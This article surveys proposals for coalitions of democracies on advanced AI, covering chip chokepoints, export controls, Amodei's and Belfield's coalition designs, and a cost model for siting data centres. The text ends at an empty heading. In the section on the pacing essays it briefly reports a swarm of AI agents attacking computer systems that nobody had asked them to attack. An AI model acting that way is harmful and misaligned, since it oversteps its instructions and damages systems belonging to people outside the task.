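# Coalitions of democracies for advanced AI, and technology sharing as a way to win members

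## What a coalition of democracies for AI would be

A coalition of democracies for AI is a proposed group of democratic states that would coordinate on building, supplying or governing advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters want democracies, rather than China or other authoritarian states, to lead in the technology, and they generally doubt that any one country can hold that lead alone. Many would also offer undecided states chips, models or other benefits in return for accepting the coalition's rules. The idea dates from around 2020. No existing group fully fits this description. The closest is Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that is not limited to democracies.

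### Frontier models and the computing power behind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can write software, read contracts and help plan a chemistry experiment, so a government cannot easily separate the civilian product from the military one.

To train such a model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process a very large body of text and other data. The training software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, and the supplier or its government can cut off that access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and after that nobody can take them back.

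The computing power that all this takes is usually called "compute". Training once dominated spending on it, but running models for users and experimenting on new ones appear to take a growing share, according to a paper on overseas data centres from Brookings, a Washington think tank. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that compute responds better to policy than AI's other two main inputs, talent and data. A data centre is useful as soon as it comes online, whereas training researchers takes years. Chips are physical objects, so governments can track them in a way they cannot track data, and very few companies make them. The paper also quotes researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing as saying that there is no AI without chips.

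According to the Carnegie paper, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, 14 percent were in China, and less than 5 percent were in the European Union.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Making an AI chip involves several chokepoints, which are in different countries.

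American companies, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the leading AI chips, using specialised software that also comes largely from American firms. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project a pattern onto silicon using light of very short wavelength. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that supplies them. MacroPolo, a research outlet on China's economy, estimates that each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

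The factory is usually in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, which few other companies can do at the required density.

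The step that limits AI chip production changes from year to year. In 2025 the four American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Epoch AI infers from this that memory and packaging were the bottlenecks. By May 2026 the three memory makers had effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the Dutch lithography machines for them.

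The United States and its allies depend on each other. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, optics, wafers, semiconductor materials, memory and production equipment, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The United States supplies processors, models and cloud services. At least one chokepoint lies outside this group. China has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, which chips and data centres need, and Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, notes that Beijing has already restricted their export.

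Governments use chokepoints mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology, or access to it, to foreign countries or people. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) records that by 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch controls blocked the sale of certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. In December 2024 alone, the Korean company Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. A new round of American controls then effectively closed that market. American demand soon absorbed the supply, but an ally whose companies lose sales to American controls cannot count on that every time.

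### Four meanings of "coalition"

Writers on the subject use the word for at least four arrangements, which ask very different things of their members.

The lightest form of coalition is a set of shared rules. Members agree on how developers must test a model before release, which accidents they must report and which uses to forbid, so companies face compatible demands in each market. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, one international body would set these kinds of standards and another would develop frontier models and distribute access to them.

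A shared supply chain requires more of members, who sell one another chips and chipmaking machines freely and refuse to sell them to adversaries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposes this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Because only a few countries control the key steps in making chips, such a group can be small, but it can also fail if just one of them keeps selling to adversaries.

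A coalition could also share data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe such a coalition as "a loose network of partners" with no formal organisation and no need to agree on every point of AI policy. Canada, for instance, would contribute hydroelectric power and Norway capital. A government can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil and set conditions for its operator, but hosting the data centre does not give the government control of the models. In the paper's example, a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign infrastructure.

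The most demanding arrangement is a joint project, in which members fund one organisation to train frontier models. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor as precedents, and suggests that it may be easier to keep frontier development safe and secure inside one international institution than across many separate ones. Proposals differ on whether to include the United States. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute, talent and data to build competitive models themselves.

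Evidence that one of these arrangements would work does not show that the others would. For example, allied control of most of the chip supply chain is a good reason to expect joint export controls to be effective, but only weak evidence that a dozen governments could run a competitive AI laboratory together.

### Reasons for sharing the technology

Any coalition that holds something valuable has to decide whom to share it with. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of work for the research institute GovAI, distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: the resources for developing AI (compute, data, training methods), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

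People who favour sharing have different reasons. Some appeal to fairness, arguing that everyone bears part of the risk from AI and so should have part of the benefit. Others in this group want poorer countries to grow faster or to be able to build their own systems. Companies and their home governments want profit and a larger share of the world market at China's expense. Still others treat technology as an inducement, which a state gets only if it joins an arrangement or keeps its rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses using sharing this way in a safety treaty, where it could draw in states that are not at the forefront of AI. One precedent outside AI is the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on biological diversity under which countries that provide genetic resources receive a share of the benefits, roughly as payment in a deal.

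A single shipment of chips can serve all these purposes, but each calls for different terms. A donor moved by fairness would give to the poorest countries and ask little in return. A seller would supply whoever can pay. An inducement works only if the coalition withholds it from states that stay out, and only if it is better than what those states can get without joining, including from a rival supplier. The market may make the coalition's offer less attractive. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and that the price of access to advanced models has been falling fast. They add that some sharing arrangements leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which a supplier with geopolitical aims may want even though the recipient will see it as a drawback.

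### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

The first plans covered more than AI. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, Cohen and Fontaine (2020) warned that China had overtaken the United States in facial and voice recognition, 5G, digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones. They thought America still had an advantage in AI and semiconductors but had fallen behind China in developing an overall strategy for using such technologies. They proposed a "T-12", a club of technologically advanced democracies that would harmonise their policies.

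Eight days later the think tank that Fontaine headed, the Center for a New American Security, published a fuller design. CNAS (2020) named eleven core members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At the launch, Fontaine described a practical agenda of sharing information, rearranging supply chains, setting norms for the use of technology and agreeing on export controls, with joint research as a more ambitious extra. Marietje Schaake, the keynote speaker and a former member of the European Parliament, said that the report selected countries by technological capacity, whereas she preferred a coalition of democracies that would work out a democratic way of governing technology (CNAS, *Transcript from Common Code*, 2020). She also feared that picking individual EU states would weaken the Union. The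 proposals of 2026 still differ on whether members should qualify by their politics or by their technology.

Feldstein raised other objections in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, written after the US election of November 2020. He doubted that one group could both deny technology to China and promote democratic norms, since the two aims differ in scope and policymakers have limited time and resources. A club of ten or twelve rich countries would also leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where the competition with China was taking place. Europe and the United States also disagreed about privacy, regulation and the use of data.

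*Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, a plan devoted to AI by Imbrie and Fedasiuk from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended that the United States and its allies defend themselves against technology theft and digital authoritarianism, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommended pooling research resources and promoting common standards abroad, including through help for developing countries. The United States already had some goodwill to draw on, since 80 percent of officials in a CSET survey covering more than a dozen allies and partners said their country considered it a reliable partner on AI.

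The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had set up, took the idea into official US advice in its final report of 2021. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of that report, called for an Emerging Technology Coalition to align members' policies in seven areas:

- standards and norms
- joint research
- democracy and human rights
- data sharing
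- the protection of innovation, including export controls and investment screening
- talent
- a programme of digital aid for other countries

It also proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States, where allies would pool researchers and resources. The institute was the closest these early plans came to a joint project. In 2023, Ho and colleagues thought it might conceivably grow into a project that built frontier models, but warned that this would be very expensive.

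### What had changed by 2026

Governments began to treat the models themselves as a security matter. Amodei dates the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He says its ability to find and exploit software flaws showed that models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He sells such models, but governments reacted in much the same way. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes new anxiety about cybersecurity among middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight, such as Japan, Canada and Britain. In the same weeks, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. Later in June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two leading models, which made dependence on American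 suppliers a practical worry.

Costs had also outgrown what most governments can pay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at some $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP. The European Union's tender for large AI data centres, which opened in July, offers up to €10 billion of public money. These figures aren't directly comparable, since much of the American capacity serves paying customers. The cost of building a frontier developer from nothing is a better comparison. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that this would take $500 billion over four years and concludes that no middle power could fund it alone. He admits that he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only the right order of magnitude, but even half that sum would be beyond most national budgets.

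### Five positions and three questions

Proposals now fall into five broad positions:

- A coalition led by the United States would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries, broadly as Amodei proposes.
- Allied democracies would host and finance much more of the world's compute, in the loose network that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe.
- A bloc of middle powers would train frontier models of its own without the United States, along the lines that Leicht sets out.
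- Governments would choose partners for what they can supply and where they stand towards China, whether or not they are democracies, which is roughly how Pax Silica works.
- Rivals and poorer countries would have a place from the start, because, as Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues, an engineered disease or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders.

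Views of such a coalition differ on three questions. The first is whether democracy affects how a country develops AI. If it has little effect, a group of democracies has no special claim over any other alliance. The second is whether offers of technology bring states in and keep them there when a rival may offer something similar with fewer conditions. The third is whether members can rely on what the coalition offers if one government still controls the most valuable parts of it.

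## The case for a coalition led by the United States

The case for a coalition led by the United States begins with the power that advanced AI could give a government. If AI systems can soon do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, a government with enough chips could assign the equivalent of millions of extra experts to any problem. Amodei imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million experts, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, and others on weapons, intelligence and science. AI would then matter more than any single weapon, because it would speed up work on all weapons as well as the growth of the economy that pays for them.

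A small gap between countries could therefore have large effects. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. *2028* (2026), a policy paper that his company, Anthropic, published in May, adds that an army could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks rather than years. For example, it argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else could find the same flaws.

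The leading country would also have a large say in the rules. Its companies would supply much of the world, and its government would negotiate with rivals from a strong position. Supporters want democracies to have that influence, partly because they expect AI to replace the human enforcers that repression now depends on.

Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap energy, but not enough advanced chips. Because the United States and its allies can make those chips only by working together, they should supply one another and refuse to supply China. Anthropic expects the resulting lead to reinforce itself, because better technology makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, and new partners enlarge both the market for American AI and the group that sets the rules.

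All of this assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* states this assumption and says its plans would be much less compelling if it were false.

### From the "entente" to a coalition with entry standards

Amodei first set out the plan, under the name "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei thought that a temporary lead might be enough to start this process, and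 that democracies might be able to make that lead durable.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay of June 2026, keeps the carrot and the stick but says much more about what members would do. It lists six operating goals:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment and jointly deny both to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence services cooperate against misuse.
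- They spread AI's economic benefits within the coalition and help bring them to developing countries, for example by aligning the approval of medicines so that AI-enabled drugs pass through testing faster.
- They defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI, which means producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing capacity, and sharing intelligence.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
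- They coordinate economic policy, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

These goals don't all require the same membership. Denying chips to adversaries only makes sense if some countries stay outside the coalition. But rules against AI-assisted biological weapons work better the more countries follow them, including adversaries, a point critics of exclusion emphasize.

The goal on repression makes this a coalition of democracies rather than an ordinary alliance. Members must have safeguards similar to those that Amodei proposes for the United States, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and an end to the government's purchase of bulk personal data from private companies. He says that current American law permits those purchases, so his standard, read strictly, would require the United States to change its law before it qualified for the coalition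 it is supposed to lead.

Amodei would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", which he expects to join readily. Less aligned countries could follow once they were willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that still relied on repression. The essay leaves open who would decide whether a country meets the standards, and whether a member that became more repressive would lose its chips. The United States would probably decide by default, since it issues the export licences for American chips.

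### What the pacing essays changed

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

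The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, keeps these steps and the coalition's main bargain, and turns the second step into an outline for legislation. Amodei still rejects a pause, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), a widely read AI blogger, notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's specific requests on China are three export-control bills.

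The June and autumn positions differ on China's role and on how to use the lead. In June, the main choice for an authoritarian state was to meet the coalition's standards or face containment. By the autumn, the position also included negotiating with China while it was still outside the coalition. This was a shift in emphasis, since Anthropic's May paper already favoured safety talks with Chinese experts.

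Slowing down also reduces the lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not erode the United States' advantage, but this is true only if China also slows down or export controls hold it back by at least as much. The controls therefore matter more in the November plan than they did in June.

Amodei has a large commercial interest in what he proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. In Anthropic's picture of a good outcome in 2028, every leading laboratory is American and Chinese firms sell to few countries besides autocracies. That outcome would benefit Anthropic even if it made no one safer. Amodei's argument could still be right, and some of his proposals, such as mandatory testing and a government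 power to block releases, would constrain his own company. But his interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence on the policies that would also profit Anthropic, especially export controls and the promotion of American AI abroad.

### An inner alliance and a joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similar design four months before the "entente". In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He proposed two circles of partners. Close democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the effort itself, as Britain and the United States had pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. A wider group, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety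 rules and not building their own superintelligence. The government has not taken charge, and private companies still build America's leading models, but most later versions of the plan include the two circles.

The wartime precedent is less encouraging for allies than it may sound. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada mostly gave research and scientists to an American project, had no part in its decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

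Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, offers the most detailed plan for an inner circle. He proposes a public-private partnership in which the US government, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. His preferred template is the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads it, the American company Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies belong to one of three tiers according to how much they pay. The tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

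The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large cluster and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot worked, they would scale up. Private and national projects might later merge into the partnership, which could for a time become the preferred or even the only buyer of the best chips. Belfield expects three advantages over a project run by the United States alone.

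First, computing clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. A joint project would spread the debt over several governments and bring in companies that already want to invest.

Allies also have resources that the United States lacks. Besides the chip supply chain, Belfield lists British and Canadian researchers and the cheap energy of Canada, France and Scandinavia. These resources give allies some leverage, since in principle they could use them for their own project. He considers that option a distant second best for the allies, though.

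The last advantage, which he calls structural, comes from having more governments involved. A government that needs its partners' money has to explain its plans to them, so one leader is less likely to make a reckless decision in secret. An adversary might also worry less about a surprise attack, because Washington would find it hard to prepare one without its partners noticing. Redacted versions of the records that partners exchange about training runs could also help reassure the adversary.

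Belfield compares the joint project with a purely private and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the difficulties he goes on to describe help explain the low one for feasibility.

Making decisions jointly is the hardest of these problems. Consensus could lead to gridlock, and under majority voting the allies could outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, who could complain or leave. The American government might also refuse to share any benefits, and he doubts that a joint project could survive that. Each new partner could give spies another way in, so he proposes putting the clusters in the United States under the protection of American security agencies.

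Each of these solutions weakens the structural advantage. If the cluster is in America, and American agencies guard it and Washington decides how to use it, then an ally's main protection is the threat to leave. That threat is serious from the Netherlands, which could stop supplying lithography machines. It is much weaker from a country that has contributed only money, because the money will already have been spent on construction in Texas or Virginia.

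### Denying chips and the machines that make them

The denial half of the plan needs two kinds of export control, because each would be much weaker without the other. Controls on chips limit how many models a rival can train and how widely it can run them. Controls on chipmaking equipment stop the rival from making its own replacements.

The United States imposed its first sweeping export controls unilaterally in October 2022, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The controls have since become an accepted part of American strategy. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that they were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. Six months earlier, Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, had urged another Senate committee to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

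There is decent evidence that export controls are hurting China. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and struggles to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories say the shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Their statements carry some weight because Chinese officials and state media prefer to say that the controls are futile.

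The controls also have gaps. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for many such data centres. Chinese firms can still buy some older lithography machines and have them serviced. Some laboratories also train their models on the answers of American models, a shortcut called distillation, which chip controls can at best slow down.

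In June Amodei called two pending bills, MATCH and AI OVERWATCH, a good first step towards closing such gaps. Both bills and a third, the Chip Security Act, are now close to becoming law. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the main provision of AI OVERWATCH would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. MATCH deals with chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act is meant to help trace where exported chips end up. Belfield describes one way to do this, which is to send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. If someone has moved the chip to China, its reply will take slightly longer than if it were in Europe.

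Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed, agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, contains all three measures. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). They were not yet law on the morning of 9 December, when the Swedish news site Techkoll reported that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

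Even if they pass, China will still be able to get some advanced chips. The United States still allows sales to China, case by case, of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. The minimum term of the Blackwell ban is also short compared with the lasting advantage that Amodei has in mind.

### Whether a lead can be made to last

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a lead in AI would bring safety or influence for good. Amodei assumes a three-year gap in his comparison with swordsmen and Marines. In a May 2026 paper, his company, Anthropic, estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It hoped that tighter controls and an end to distillation might extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months, which would still be shorter than the gap Amodei assumes.

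Supporters can reply that a year's lead will matter more as AI speeds up its own development, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find methods that use its compute more efficiently. They may be right, but the Chinese models of 2026 were only months behind despite a very large shortage of chips. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation. If that is correct, closing the loopholes should widen the gap. The other possible explanation is that extra compute extends a lead less than supporters assume, in which case stricter controls would achieve less than they hope. If Congress passes the new legislation, the results may help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

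A rival two years behind will have today's capabilities in two years. The lead will matter after that only if the coalition uses the time to gain something that outlasts the lead.

Better defences are the most convincing benefit that a lead in AI could bring. With early access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025, and those flaws will stay fixed when others have equally capable models. A lead could also allow more time for safety work, because a developer well ahead of its foreign rivals can test a model for longer. But a lead over China doesn't reduce competition among American companies, so Amodei's September plan also needs an agreement between them.

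Influence over other countries is less certain. Anthropic accepts that the best models alone would not secure it, and describes a future in which China wins much of the world market with cheaper systems that are nearly as good. It also rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has won for good.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military dominance. Wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies, and China is strong in several of these. The Cairo Review similarly calls the advantages of reaching human-level AI first "unspecified". Amodei would presumably answer that sufficiently capable AI would transform factories and logistics too. It might, but robots and power plants take time to build, and a lead of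 a year or two may end before they are ready.

A rival may also act before the lead becomes decisive. In Belfield's analysis, a state that expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten escalation, which could range from cyberattacks to a blockade or military strikes. The more decisive the coalition says its advantage will be, the more reason it gives Beijing to consider such threats.

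The remaining option is an agreement with China, which could outlast the lead that produced it. Anthropic believes the prospects for productive talks are best when the United States is far ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress in order to win a mutual slowdown. The two views are compatible if the coalition treats its advantage as something to bargain with. Export controls can secure an agreement only if the United States is willing to relax some of them in return, but Amodei's plan so far is to keep them in place while negotiating.

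## The case for spreading data centres and capital across allied democracies

Besides using export controls to hold a rival back, democracies could widen their lead by building more data centres, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States cannot build enough of them alone. They want allied democracies to host and finance a larger share, coordinating through bilateral deals and small groups. Their aim is for more of the construction to happen in democracies, not for faster construction overall. A year earlier, CNAS (2025) proposed a similar but smaller plan, in which Australia and Britain would help the United States get round its domestic bottlenecks through AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership.

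### Why the United States might not manage alone

The main constraint is electricity. AI data centres will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant. The American grid has roughly 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but between 2000 and 2023 it gained the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock supply. Connecting a new power source took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two before 2008.

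Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. Without this option, American building times would be closer to Germany's. The advantage may not last, because GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and it is hard to power the biggest data centres with on-site turbines.

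Political opposition is growing too. Developers have moved fast partly because they could choose friendly states, but legislators in three of those states, Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed bills to block new data centres. Some customers also need computing power close to home, either because privacy law requires it or because uses such as robotics and live translation need faster responses than a data centre on another continent can provide. The Gulf monarchies could supply some of the missing capacity, but the Carnegie paper warns against relying on them, citing their ties to Beijing and the risk of war.

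How much allied sites would add depends on whether companies run out of electricity or chips first. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. If so, a new site in Finland would let it run chips it could not otherwise use. But a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has also limited the supply of AI chips. If chips are the scarcer input, the Finnish site would mostly get chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas, and the coalition would move compute without adding much to the total.

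### The financial model

To find out what attracts developers to a country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. In the model, a large technology company pays for the data centre from its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

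The model compares the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes with the revenue from renting out the chips over twelve years of operation. It assumes that each GB200 earns $10 an hour at first, that the chips are in use 70 percent of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. At the end, it adds eight times the average annual operating profit to represent what the business would then be worth. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year.

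For a site in the United States, the result is a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Changing one assumption at a time then shows what matters most:

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| It opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| It opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| It loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
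| Servers face a 20 percent tariff, of which buyers bear 60 percent | $172 million |
| It needs more cooling because the climate is hot | $60 million |

Delay costs so much because it postpones all the profits. If $10 billion of value arrives a year late, discounting at 6 percent lowers its present value by about $570 million, close to the model's figure. Electricity matters less than many people assume, because chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the upfront investment and cost much the same everywhere.

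The model estimates that a company could open a data centre in 24 months in Texas, while an identical one in Germany would take 42. The extra 18 months would cost the company $877 million. If the German government paid the whole electricity bill for the life of the project, the company would save about $441 million compared with Texas. Adding a tax break as large as an American state's typical incentives would bring the total to $779 million, and the company would still do better in Texas. Opening the German site a year sooner would be worth more than either subsidy. Where paperwork rather than a lack of cables causes the delay, shortening it might cost the government very little.

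A large enough subsidy can offset the cost of delay. India offers data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about what a year's delay costs. But India gives up that revenue at every eligible site, including those that companies would have built anyway.

### Building times and the ranking of countries

The model's estimated time from project approval to first operation is about 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. The ranking by lifetime value follows these times closely. The UAE is first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States in second place, and Germany is last. A long war in the Gulf that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would push the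 UAE to sixth.

The American position is also fragile. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four are democracies, so developers would have good alternatives among America's partners. But as long as the United States stays near the top, a company has little reason, according to the model, to build in Germany or South Korea, and an appeal to democratic solidarity probably won't persuade it.

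Most of the remedies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend are therefore domestic, and a country could adopt them without a coalition. For example, grid operators could charge developers for a place in the connection queue. People in the industry report that developers drop two-thirds of their requests when they have to pay. In Texas, the operator connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading the network and limits their output when the lines are congested. Connecting a plant this way takes two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the United States. Data centres could also cut their demand at peak times. If they did so for 1 percent of the time, the American and European grids could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres, according to the International Energy Agency.

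The coalition itself would do less. Members might screen each other's investments faster, recognise each other's safety tests and invest together in critical minerals. Washington could also give them preferential access to American chips. The Biden administration tried a version of this in January 2025 with a rule that sorted countries into tiers, partly by their security ties to the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer a version that Washington negotiates with its allies. That would take more commitment than their loose network otherwise requires, because members would have to agree on who qualifies and how to secure the data centres.

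### How much weight the model can bear

The Carnegie paper describes its model's conclusions as "necessarily tentative" because much of the relevant information is private. Its estimates of building times also involve considerable judgement. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged 20 large projects and got 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the sample probably favours fast projects. For grid-connected sites in India, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. They have moderate-to-high confidence in the American estimates and moderate-to-low confidence in the rest.

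The estimates also leave out early planning and land permits, which can take a long time and are hard to compare between countries. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre there, while the model's estimate for a grid-connected site in India is 39 months. The estimates may therefore leave out some of the delay that governments are best placed to shorten.

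A bigger problem is that the model assumes the same revenue in every country. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to lifetime value, which more than offsets the loss from a one-year delay. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what cloud companies charge for an older generation of chips, prices in most of the countries were within a 10 percent band, but South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. In the model, a lasting difference of that size would far outweigh the effect of South Korea's slow construction. The researchers acknowledge that the country may be more competitive than its rank suggests, but note that these prices are for running models rather than training them, and could change.

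These weaknesses affect the ranking of countries more than the finding about delay, which follows from simple discounting wherever data centres are very profitable. If demand for AI fell, each year of delay would forfeit less profit and electricity prices would matter more. The finding also concerns ordinary commercial sites. A 100-megawatt data centre is now too small to train a frontier model, and one ten times that size may depend on factors the analysis barely covers, such as whether any local grid can supply it.

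### What allies would add

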